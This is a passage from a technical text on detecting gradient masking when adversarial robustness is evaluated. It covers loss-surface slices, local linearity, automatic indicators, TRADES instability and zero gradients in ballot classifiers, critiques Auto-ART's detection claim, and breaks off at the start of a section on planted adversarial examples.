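A finite difference tests the slope of the loss at one point. To see how the loss behaves farther from an image, where an attack searches, an evaluator can plot it over a two-dimensional slice of the input space around the image or summarize the shape of the loss surface in a single number.

### Drawing a slice

The evaluator picks two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and computes the loss on a grid of values for $a$ and $b$:

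$$z(a,b) = L(\theta,\; x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2,\; y).$$

A 41-by-41 grid takes 1,681 model evaluations. Both directions have to be changes to the image. Many published loss plots vary the network's weights instead, and *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found no clear relation between the shape of those plots and robustness.

Setting $d_1$ to the sign of the gradient shows how the loss changes along the FGSM step. If the evaluator already has an adversarial example, setting $d_1$ to the direction towards it shows whether the loss rises all the way there or dips first. $d_2$ is usually a random vector of $+1$s and $-1$s, perpendicular to $d_1$. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular anyway. A formula in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives a typical cosine of about 0.014 between two random vectors the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where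 0 means exactly perpendicular.

Such plots are easy to misread at the edges. If both directions consist of $+1$s and $-1$s, some pixels move by $|a|+|b|$, so the inputs within the budget form a diamond. Half of a square plot running from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ lies outside this diamond, and a peak there isn't an adversarial example because it exceeds the budget.

It also helps to mark two values of the cross-entropy loss on the plot. With ten classes, a loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ means that the correct class has a probability below 10%, so some other class must have more and the model is wrong. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) marks this threshold in its plots of attack results. A loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model is right. Between these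 two values, the model may be right or wrong.

### How each shape defeats an attack

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* plots the loss along the gradient direction, averaged over several images. The loss rises quickly and stays high on an undefended network, and rises much less on a robust one. On a network with masked gradients, it rises sharply very close to the image and then drops.

In that last shape, the gradient points toward higher loss, but only up to a small peak, and FGSM steps over the peak to a point where the loss is low. In the most extreme case in the paper, an FGSM attack with a budget of 16/255 raised the test accuracy of a network trained on FGSM examples of that size from 71.0% to 88.5%. PGD reduced accuracy to zero, but with short steps it can get stuck on such a peak, which is why a random first step helped against Inception v3.

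A plateau has no visible slope, so PGD may barely move. A very robust model would also produce a plateau that covers the whole budget, so this result needs a second test.

Cliffs are plateaus in the loss with a sudden jump, and they are typical of defenses that round pixels. PGD stops before the jump, but SPSA and Square can cross it.

A spiky loss surface has many narrow peaks close together. Successive gradients point in unrelated directions, so PGD moves erratically and ends on a nearby peak. The final loss should then vary a lot between random starting points. If the spikes come from randomness in the defense, averaging with EOT should flatten them.

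### Slices of logit pairing

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of an Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples, they used the sign of the network's own gradient as the first direction and the sign of a different Inception model's gradient as the second. The second direction was unusually informative because they knew it produced adversarial examples that transferred to the target, so the plot included an effective attack direction as well as an ineffective one. They also enlarged the centre of the plot, because the misleading curvature was very close to the input image.

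Slices became common in evaluations because of adversarial logit pairing, a defense that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Logits are the scores a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that the defense raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

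Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 0.6% accuracy on the released model at the same budget of 16/255. Their attack made the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. They first ran the developers' evaluation code, and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the two figures may describe different networks.

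Engstrom and colleagues plotted slices of the loss surface along the sign of the gradient and a random direction. They found that logit pairing "sometimes" made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. Plots of the loss during the attack showed that PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network but still succeeded. The slices helped explain why the defense's robustness had been overestimated, but running PGD for more steps had already revealed this.

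Mosbach and colleagues examined the whole family of methods, including two that take less computation and use no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unchanged images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 76.5/255, with step sizes on the same 255-step scale.

| Training | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | SPSA | PGD, 200 steps of 50 | Same, 10,000 restarts |
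|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss surface along two random directions around each of the first eight test images. With clean logit pairing, the surface had many local maxima, which fits the table, where only a huge number of restarts found most of the adversarial examples. With adversarial logit pairing, the loss had a local maximum at the image itself, so it fell in every plotted direction. That looks like a surface that could trap PGD, yet accuracy was still 88.9% after 10,000 restarts, slightly higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether this is real robustness or a distortion of the loss that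 even their strongest attack couldn't overcome.

On CIFAR-10, the mismatch went the other way. The loss slices for adversarial logit pairing looked smooth and suitable for gradient attacks, but ten-step PGD left 23.6% accuracy, while 400 larger steps left 11.7%. Adding a hundred restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The smooth slices were reasonable evidence that restarts would add little, but they did not show that ten steps were far too few.

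Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 PGD runs on single MNIST images. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss above 2.30. This kind of plot is arguably more useful than a slice because the runs can move in all 784 pixel directions. By contrast, the final losses had clustered tightly on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

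### Local linearity

If the loss were exactly linear throughout the budget, and the computed gradient were correct, one gradient step would find the worst input. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure how far the loss departs from a straight line. Their local linearity measure is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget (a small value means a nearly linear loss):

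$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\,\big|.$$

Take an image with two pixels, a loss of 0.10, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a budget of 0.1. The linear prediction at $(+0.1, -0.1)$ is $0.10 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.40$. Suppose the actual losses at the four corners of the budget are these:

| Change $\delta$ | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Error |
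|---|---|---|---|
| $(+0.1, -0.1)$ | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| $(+0.1, +0.1)$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $(-0.1, -0.1)$ | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| $(-0.1, +0.1)$ | -0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If no point between the corners has a larger error, $\gamma = 2.5$. FGSM follows the gradient to the first corner and reaches a loss of only 0.15. The adversarial example is at the third corner, where the linear prediction was for the loss to fall to zero.

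Qin and colleagues prove a bound that follows directly from the definition:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

If both the slope and $\gamma$ are small, the loss can't rise much anywhere within the perturbation budget. They tracked $\gamma$ while training CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples at 8/255, then attacked the finished networks.

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ | Accuracy under a strong attack |
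|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 46.14% |

One or two training steps were useless, but four were nearly as good as sixteen. When Qin and colleagues used $\gamma$ itself as the training penalty, two steps were enough to reach 44.50% accuracy. This makes it more likely that the curvature was a cause of the failure rather than a side effect. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) had already noted that adversarial training flattens the loss surface, so that simple attacks do almost as well as complex ones on the trained networks.

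A large $\gamma$ doesn't establish masking, however. Cross-entropy loss can't be negative, but the linear prediction can. Moving every pixel against the gradient gives a predicted loss of $L(x) - \epsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. It follows that

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) \ge \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 - L(x).$$

A network with a low loss and a steep gradient therefore has a large $\gamma$ even if its gradient leads straight to an adversarial example.

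A more serious problem is that a small measured $\gamma$ may be an underestimate. Finding the maximum is itself an attack, which Qin and colleagues ran with 50 steps of PGD. The result is a lower bound on the true $\gamma$, and masked gradients can make it too low. In the worst case, when a defense rounds pixels, a search that starts at the original image never moves, and the measured $\gamma$ is zero, a perfect score.

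Another measure, local linearity error, doesn't use the gradient. It takes two random points within the budget and a third point between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value on a straight line between the losses at the other two. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) computed this error on 10,000 ImageNet images and found it about a hundred times smaller for two robust models than for a normally trained one. For the adversarially trained model, the standard deviation was six times the mean, so a few images probably account for most of the error. Random points can also miss a narrow region of high loss, for the same reason that random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples.

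### Scores that are meant to measure masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security*, an unfinished preprint by a single researcher, tests five cheap scores on CIFAR-10 networks:

- The length of the gradient.
- The relative error of a linear prediction, much like local linearity but applied to a class score.
- The cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD produce.
- The average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps, called PGD collinearity.
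- The similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a nearby point on the decision boundary.

The paper recommends FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity, and reports that the comparison with the boundary performed worst. A low value of either recommended score is supposed to indicate masking. All figures below are for a budget of 8/255, except those for PGD collinearity, which have no stated budget.

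| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Trained on FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Feature scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
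| Trained on PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The undefended network scores as badly as the one trained on FGSM examples, although it has no defense to mask gradients. PGD breaks both completely. A low score here means that the first gradient poorly predicts where PGD ends up, which weakens FGSM but not necessarily PGD.

PGD overstates robust accuracy most on the networks trained with adversarial interpolation and feature scatter, by 34.5 and 28.5 points. Yet both have much better scores than the undefended network, so ranking the networks by either score would give a badly wrong order of where PGD is least reliable. The scores do track the failure of FGSM, as expected, since the paper validated them mainly by their correlation with the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks.

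The scores work better for comparing a defense with a robust network of the same architecture. Compared with the PGD-trained network, both adversarial interpolation and feature scatter look suspicious. The paper says such a reference is necessary because the scores depend on the architecture. It also concedes that a model with a very non-linear loss isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### TRADES and the random seed

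Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found masking in some training runs but not in others with identical settings. TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The table compares two CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in the random seed.

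| Run | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run looks better in the first two columns, so a researcher who picks the network with the highest PGD accuracy would choose the masked one. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. At their default settings, with $\beta = 3$, 7 of 10 runs were unstable, compared with all 10 at $\beta = 1$ and none at $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10, only one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$, and none were at the higher values.

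Slices of the unstable network were jagged, and those of the regular network were not. To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used two measures. The first-order stationary condition, FOSC, estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point $x^k$ where the attack stopped, if the gradient there were accurate:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - (x^k - x)\cdot\nabla_x L(x^k).$$

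Suppose the final gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the budget is 0.1. If the attack stopped at a change of $(+0.1, -0.1)$, it moved each coordinate as far as the budget allows in the direction of the gradient's sign, and its FOSC is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. If it stopped at $(-0.1, -0.1)$, its FOSC is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so it hadn't converged. The other measure, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), compares the signs of the gradients at different steps of the attack. It resembles PGD collinearity, and low values mean that the gradient kept changing direction.

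In the unstable run, both measures changed sharply at the same epoch, while PGD accuracy moved only slightly. Around then, the network sometimes classified perturbed training images more accurately than unchanged ones. Some runs later recovered on their own. Li and colleagues imitated this recovery by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold. With the same seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, which is almost the same as in regular runs.

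This is the best evidence that a measure that takes little compute can detect masking as it happens, though only for one training method. Like $\gamma$, FOSC still misses masking when the gradient is zero, because FOSC is then zero too. It is also zero when PGD has converged to a poor local maximum, because it only tests whether the attack has converged.

### What two directions leave out

A plot of the loss on a two-dimensional slice around a CIFAR-10 image covers only 2 of the input's 3,072 dimensions. If both directions are random, the plot may reveal almost nothing, for the same reason that random sampling finds so few adversarial examples. For a linear model with equal weights, the slice would look nearly flat even if FGSM broke the model easily.

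Plotting the loss along random directions can also make a saddle point look like a local maximum. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) shows that random projections rarely identify saddle points correctly. The paper deals with plots over a network's weights, but the geometry is the same for inputs. For example, if the loss at a point with zero gradient has curvature −1 in 3,071 directions and +1,000 in the remaining one, it falls along about 92% of random directions, although it rises steeply along one. The apparent local maxima in the slices of adversarial logit pairing could be saddle points like this.

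Including a direction towards an adversarial example solves much of this problem, but the evaluator must already have found one, and the slice can only help to explain why PGD missed it. When no adversarial example is known, a reasonable substitute is the gradient of a surrogate model, which Tramèr and colleagues used.

Results can differ just as much between images. Tramèr and colleagues searched around each of 500 images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient and fooled the Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples. At the larger budgets, they found none for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others. A slice of the loss around one image could therefore suggest that the network has no such perturbations or that it has many. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that it is easy to redraw random directions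 until a plot looks good and publish only that plot. Fixing the images and the random seed in advance prevents this. A simple way to choose the images is to take the first eight in the test set, as Mosbach and colleagues did.

The choice of loss function also affects what a plot shows. With two classes and a margin $m$ between their logits, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. As the margin falls from 20 to 10, the loss rises from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, which looks flat on an ordinary plot. A plot of the margin over the same inputs would show a steady slope towards the decision boundary. A coarse grid can also miss narrow spikes, and a vertical axis that runs to 50 hides the difference between a loss of 0.5 and one of 2.5.

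For randomized defenses, the evaluator also has to decide how to handle the randomness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) saw extreme spikes in one defense's slice when the defense drew new random numbers for each evaluation, a much smoother surface when they fixed the random numbers, and something in between when they averaged over draws. The slice should show the surface the attack will climb, so a slice for an EOT attack needs the same averaging as the attack.

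Even a carefully drawn smooth slice doesn't rule out gradient masking, since a smooth loss can lead PGD steadily away from the adversarial examples. Undefended networks have rough loss surfaces that PGD handles without difficulty, so a rough slice doesn't prove masking either. A slice is most useful as a source of specific predictions that the evaluator can test by running the attack, such as that more restarts, longer steps or averaged gradients will lower the measured accuracy.

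## Automatic indicators computed from the attack run

Pintor and colleagues replaced much of the human judgement involved in deciding whether a loss plot looks suspicious with six yes-or-no indicators. A program computes them mostly from the attack itself, using the gradient at the start, the loss at each step and the input that the attack returns. Each indicator comes with a repair for the evaluator to try if it raises an alarm.

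### The six indicators and their repairs

| Indicator | What raises an alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns an input that the model classifies correctly | Return the best point of the run |
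| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps | More steps or longer steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack a closer approximation of the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Another loss function |

The evaluator first checks ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable loss, because either problem would make a full attack a waste of time. After any repairs, the evaluator runs the attack on every test image, checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If these checks find no problem but the attack still fails, the evaluator finally attacks ten images without a perturbation limit. For the three indicators that use only ten images,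 one positive result is enough to flag a problem. The repairs for transfer failure and unconstrained attack failure are hard to automate because they require someone who understands the defense.

To test for unstable loss, the program draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and averages the relative change in the loss:

$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big).$$

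Here $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$-th random point. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.3 on average at the nearby points, $V$ is 0.15, above the threshold of 0.1. A smooth loss could hardly change this much over such a short distance. On a CIFAR-10 image with a loss of 2.0, its gradient would need a length of about 14,000 to reach the threshold, so an alarm usually means the loss is jagged or random.

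The short distance also means that the indicator misses any bump beyond the radius. A perturbation that moves every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, about 1,700 times the radius. Anyone reusing the threshold should check the code, because the published pseudo-code draws points from a small cube, not a ball. In a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, that puts them about 16 times as far from the image as points drawn from the ball.

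The test for incomplete optimization compares the last ten steps with the whole run. Let $B_t$ be the best loss that an attack of $n$ steps has reached by step $t$. Then

$$D(x) = \frac{|B_n - B_{n-10}|}{|B_n - B_0|}.$$

Suppose an attack raises the loss from 0.2 to 4.0 in the first 90 steps and to 4.2 by step 100. The last ten steps contribute 0.2 of the total gain of 4.0, or 5%, so the attack needs to run longer.

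Silent success is a fault in the attack code that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). All four returned the last point of the run, even when an earlier point had fooled the model. AutoAttack had a related problem. It returned the original image when it found no adversarial example, which makes a transfer attack look weak if the evaluator tries that output on another model.

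### Results on defenses with known flaws

Pintor and colleagues repeated published evaluations on 100 test images per model, then repaired the attacks that triggered indicators of failure. The table gives the percentage of test images that triggered each indicator, or the number of images for indicators computed on ten images.

| Model | Alarms in the original evaluation | Robust accuracy before | After repair |
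|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | None | 0% | not needed |
| Adversarially trained network | None | 48% | not needed |
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients; unconstrained failure (10 of 10) | 95% | 1% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss (10 of 10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimization (90%) | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (3 of 10) | 48% | 0% |
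| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimization (74%); unconstrained failure (8 of 10) | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure (78%) | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization (100%); unconstrained failure (10 of 10) | 75% | 3% |

These alarms were clearly right, because the repaired attacks found adversarial examples that the original attacks had missed. It is less clear how often the indicators would miss a flaw in a new defense. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defenses because other researchers had already broken them, and they set the two thresholds using the same models. The exact threshold for unstable loss hardly matters, because the average relative change was 41% and 100% for the two defenses with noisy losses (k-winners-take-all and random input transformations) and below 4% for every other model.

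Defensive distillation shows why one indicator can't replace the others. The distilled network's confidence is so high that the gradient comes out as zero. The loss therefore doesn't vary near the image, and the attack makes no progress at any point, including the last ten steps, so $V$ and $D$ were both exactly zero, the best possible scores. The fix is to compute the loss from the logits, before the softmax converts them to probabilities.

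The alarm for Ensemble Diversity, a defense that combines several networks trained to differ from each other, is weaker evidence than it seems. The original attack had only ten steps, so the last ten steps were the whole run and $D$ was automatically 1. Any ten-step attack that improves the loss at all would raise the same alarm on any network. The 100-step attack showed that the alarm was justified in this case.

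The original evaluation of the JPEG defense had two flaws. Compression isn't differentiable, so the evaluators removed it and attacked the undefended network. They also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and inputs that barely cross one network's boundary often fail on another. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to include both the compression and an extra output layer that gave misleading gradients. They also replaced DeepFool with a PGD attack that maximizes the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

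"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" detects attacks by measuring how easily the model's decision changes near an input. The revised attack on this defense used 100 steps, twice as many as before, and replaced the raw gradients, which were tiny, with their signs.

Some alarms lack this kind of confirmation. An attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, left 26% robust accuracy and triggered the indicators for unavailable gradients, silent success (12%) and unconstrained failure (3 of 10). Pintor and colleagues suggested repairs for this attack and for those on the six robust image classifiers that triggered only the unconstrained indicator, but reported no accuracy with the repairs applied. An evaluation without alarms doesn't prove robustness, and they compare their method to software testing, which can't show that a program is free of bugs.

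### When near-certainty rounds to zero

Defensive distillation produces zero gradients by design, but Mahmood and colleagues also found them in undefended ballot classifiers. They ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples only, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles but for none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

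The cause is the limited range of 32-bit numbers. With two classes, the softmax turns the logits $(z_1, z_2)$ into probabilities $(p_1, p_2)$. If the first class is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

$$(p_1, p_2) - (1, 0).$$

Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar marks. One had logits of 18.5 and -18.1, which give the wrong class a probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$. This is not zero, so the gradient still has a usable direction. The other mark had logits of 49.2 and -48.6. The wrong class should have had a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and the result came out as zero. The probabilities were then exactly $(1, 0)$ and the gradient exactly $(0, 0)$. Backpropagation multiplies this zero through every earlier layer, so the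 gradient at the image is also zero.

The wrong class's probability is approximately $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. In 32-bit floating point, this probability falls below the full-precision range when the gap exceeds about 87. The format can also store smaller numbers with fewer digits, which raises the limit to about 103 on hardware that supports them. Training can push the logits this far apart if the task is easy, such as telling clearly marked bubbles from blank ones.

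Graphics processors often use an even less precise format to save time, which can make zero gradients more common. Mahmood and colleagues report that switching this format off made training ten times slower and that the problem also occurs with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Starting the attack from a random point doesn't reliably help, because the gradient may be zero there too.

The loss function that solved the problem is a version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy:

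$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A ballot classifier has only two classes and therefore no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator. The modified loss is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit. Its gradient is always $-1$ with respect to the correct class's logit and $+1$ with respect to the wrong one's, however certain the network is.

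The table shows robust accuracy under APGD. Some networks also trained on artificial marks that were hard to classify.

| Network and training data | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with hard marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
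| ResNet-20, with hard marks | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with hard marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with hard marks | Modified DLR | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the attack failed on every image for the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, even with an unlimited perturbation budget. For the two networks trained with hard marks, measured accuracy rose as the budget grew, which it should not do. The modified loss removed both problems. The two losses gave almost identical results for CaiT, a vision transformer, so the effect of changing the loss depends on the type of network as well as the task.

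The indicator for unavailable gradients would certainly have flagged the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks. For the ResNet-20 also trained on hard marks, the gradient was zero at the first step for 179 of 1,000 images, so a random sample of ten would include at least one such image about 86% of the time. The cross-entropy attack failed on about 650 of 1,000 images at the larger budgets, so many images that started with a nonzero gradient probably reached a zero gradient later in the run. Counting zero gradients at every step would find those cases too and take almost no extra time.

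### AutoAttack's built-in warnings

AutoAttack already guards against some of these failures by running APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR. Pintor and colleagues also ran each of these on the defenses they had examined:

| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Random input transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
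| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (by transfer) | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither cross-entropy nor DLR is reliable alone. DLR succeeded on the distilled network, where cross-entropy had a zero gradient, but did much worse on deep neural rejection. That model often gives nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small and saturates the loss.

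The better result from the two versions of APGD is within two points of the repaired attack's result on four of the six defenses. For these four, an evaluator could have learned that the original accuracy was wrong by running both versions, but not why it was wrong. The indicators add more for random transformations and JPEG compression, where an attack with fixed settings needs EOT or BPDA to succeed.

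AutoAttack warns about some such cases. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for models that the standard version may not suit. Pintor and colleagues write that the warnings cover problems such as randomness and zero gradients, and were inspired by their own indicators. The warnings don't change the attack, for instance by adding EOT or replacing a troublesome layer. RobustBench's flag for evaluations in which Square beats the gradient-based attacks can separately catch some problems these warnings miss. A deterministic defense with a jagged loss, such as k-winners-take-all, triggers the unstable-loss indicator but should trigger neither the randomness warning nor the zero-gradient warning.

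### Auto-ART and its 92% detection rate

In 2026, Talluri published a testing framework, Auto-ART, that screens a model for gradient masking before running any expensive attacks. Its main signal is a score called FOSC, the same name that Li and colleagues used for their measure of whether an attack on a TRADES network had converged. Auto-ART's formula is different:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(f, X, Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)} \big\|\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big\|_2.$$

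This indicator is the average length of the gradient at the unchanged images. Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. The score is computed before any attack runs, so it can't show whether one would converge. A long gradient at the start may also help an attacker.

A zero gradient gives a score of zero, which counts as a pass. Defensive distillation and the ballot ResNet-20 trained on clear marks would therefore both get nearly perfect scores, although PGD fails on them because their gradients are nearly zero. Talluri concedes that the score is less informative for models with non-differentiable parts, but the same is true for a differentiable network whose outputs have saturated.

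The score also depends heavily on the model's confidence. With two classes, the length of the gradient is $(1-p)$ times the slope of the margin, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If the slope is 1, a model with $p = 0.7$ scores 0.3 and fails, while one with $p = 0.9999$ scores 0.0001 and passes. Neither score measures whether following the gradient leads to an adversarial example.

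Auto-ART combines FOSC with two other signals. One is the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, with an alarm at 0.15. The other is the Robustness Diagnostic Index, RDI, which measures how well a network separates the classes in its last layer before the output:

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{inter}} - d_{\mathrm{intra}}}{d_{\mathrm{inter}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. Here $d_{\mathrm{inter}}$ is the average distance between the centres of different classes, and $d_{\mathrm{intra}}$ is the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class. If these are 10 and 3, RDI is 0.7. RDI needs neither a gradient nor an attack, so it can't detect masking directly. Talluri uses it mainly to predict how models will rank under AutoAttack. The paper is inconsistent about the combination, because its formal definition replaces RDI with the gradient's sensitivity to noise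 and requires two of three signals for an alarm.

*Auto-ART* claims in its abstract that the screening "correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of flagged configurations", which would mean that 92% of its alarms are correct. But the appendix reports that the screening detected 11 of 12 configurations already known to mask their gradients. This is a detection rate, which doesn't account for false alarms, so a program that flagged every model would score 12 out of 12.

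The paper doesn't list the 12 configurations or give evidence that they mask their gradients. It also chose the FOSC threshold to reach at least 92% detection on these same 12, so the result doesn't test the threshold on new cases. Twelve cases are also very few, and Talluri gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%. FOSC alone detected 75% of them, and RDI alone detected 42%. Since FOSC can't detect a zero gradient, most of the 12 probably have large but misleading gradients, as does the Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples.

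The only named models are ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. The two highest FOSC scores, 0.11 and 0.14, exceeded the threshold and belonged to the models with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Talluri considers the low accuracy consistent with unreliable gradients, but masking would inflate the accuracy that AutoAttack measures. The paper doesn't report a stronger attack that lowers either figure, so both flags could be false alarms.

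If they are, the false-alarm rate on these ten models is 20%. Suppose an evaluator screens 100 defenses with that false-alarm rate and a 92% detection rate, and 10 of the defenses mask their gradients. The screening would flag about 9 of the 10 masked defenses and 18 of the other 90, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

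## Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

The tests described so far run an attack on the unmodified defense and look for symptoms of failure, such as a flat accuracy curve or a zero gradient. They miss an attack that fails without any of these symptoms, because nobody knows how many adversarial examples it should have found. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that removes this uncertainty. The test modifies the defended model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the defense's original attack on the modified model. That model's true robust accuracy, $R(\epsilon)$, is zero, so any robust accuracy that the attack leaves is an overestimate.

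Evaluators can use the test without a theory of why attacks fail, and it works for transfer and label-only attacks as well as gradient-based ones. But unlike the indicators of Pintor and colleagues, a failed test doesn't show how to fix the attack. The test also takes far more computation, because the evaluator has to train and attack a separate classifier for each image. The experiments on thirteen defenses took about 2,500 GPU hours.

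### Building a model that must fail

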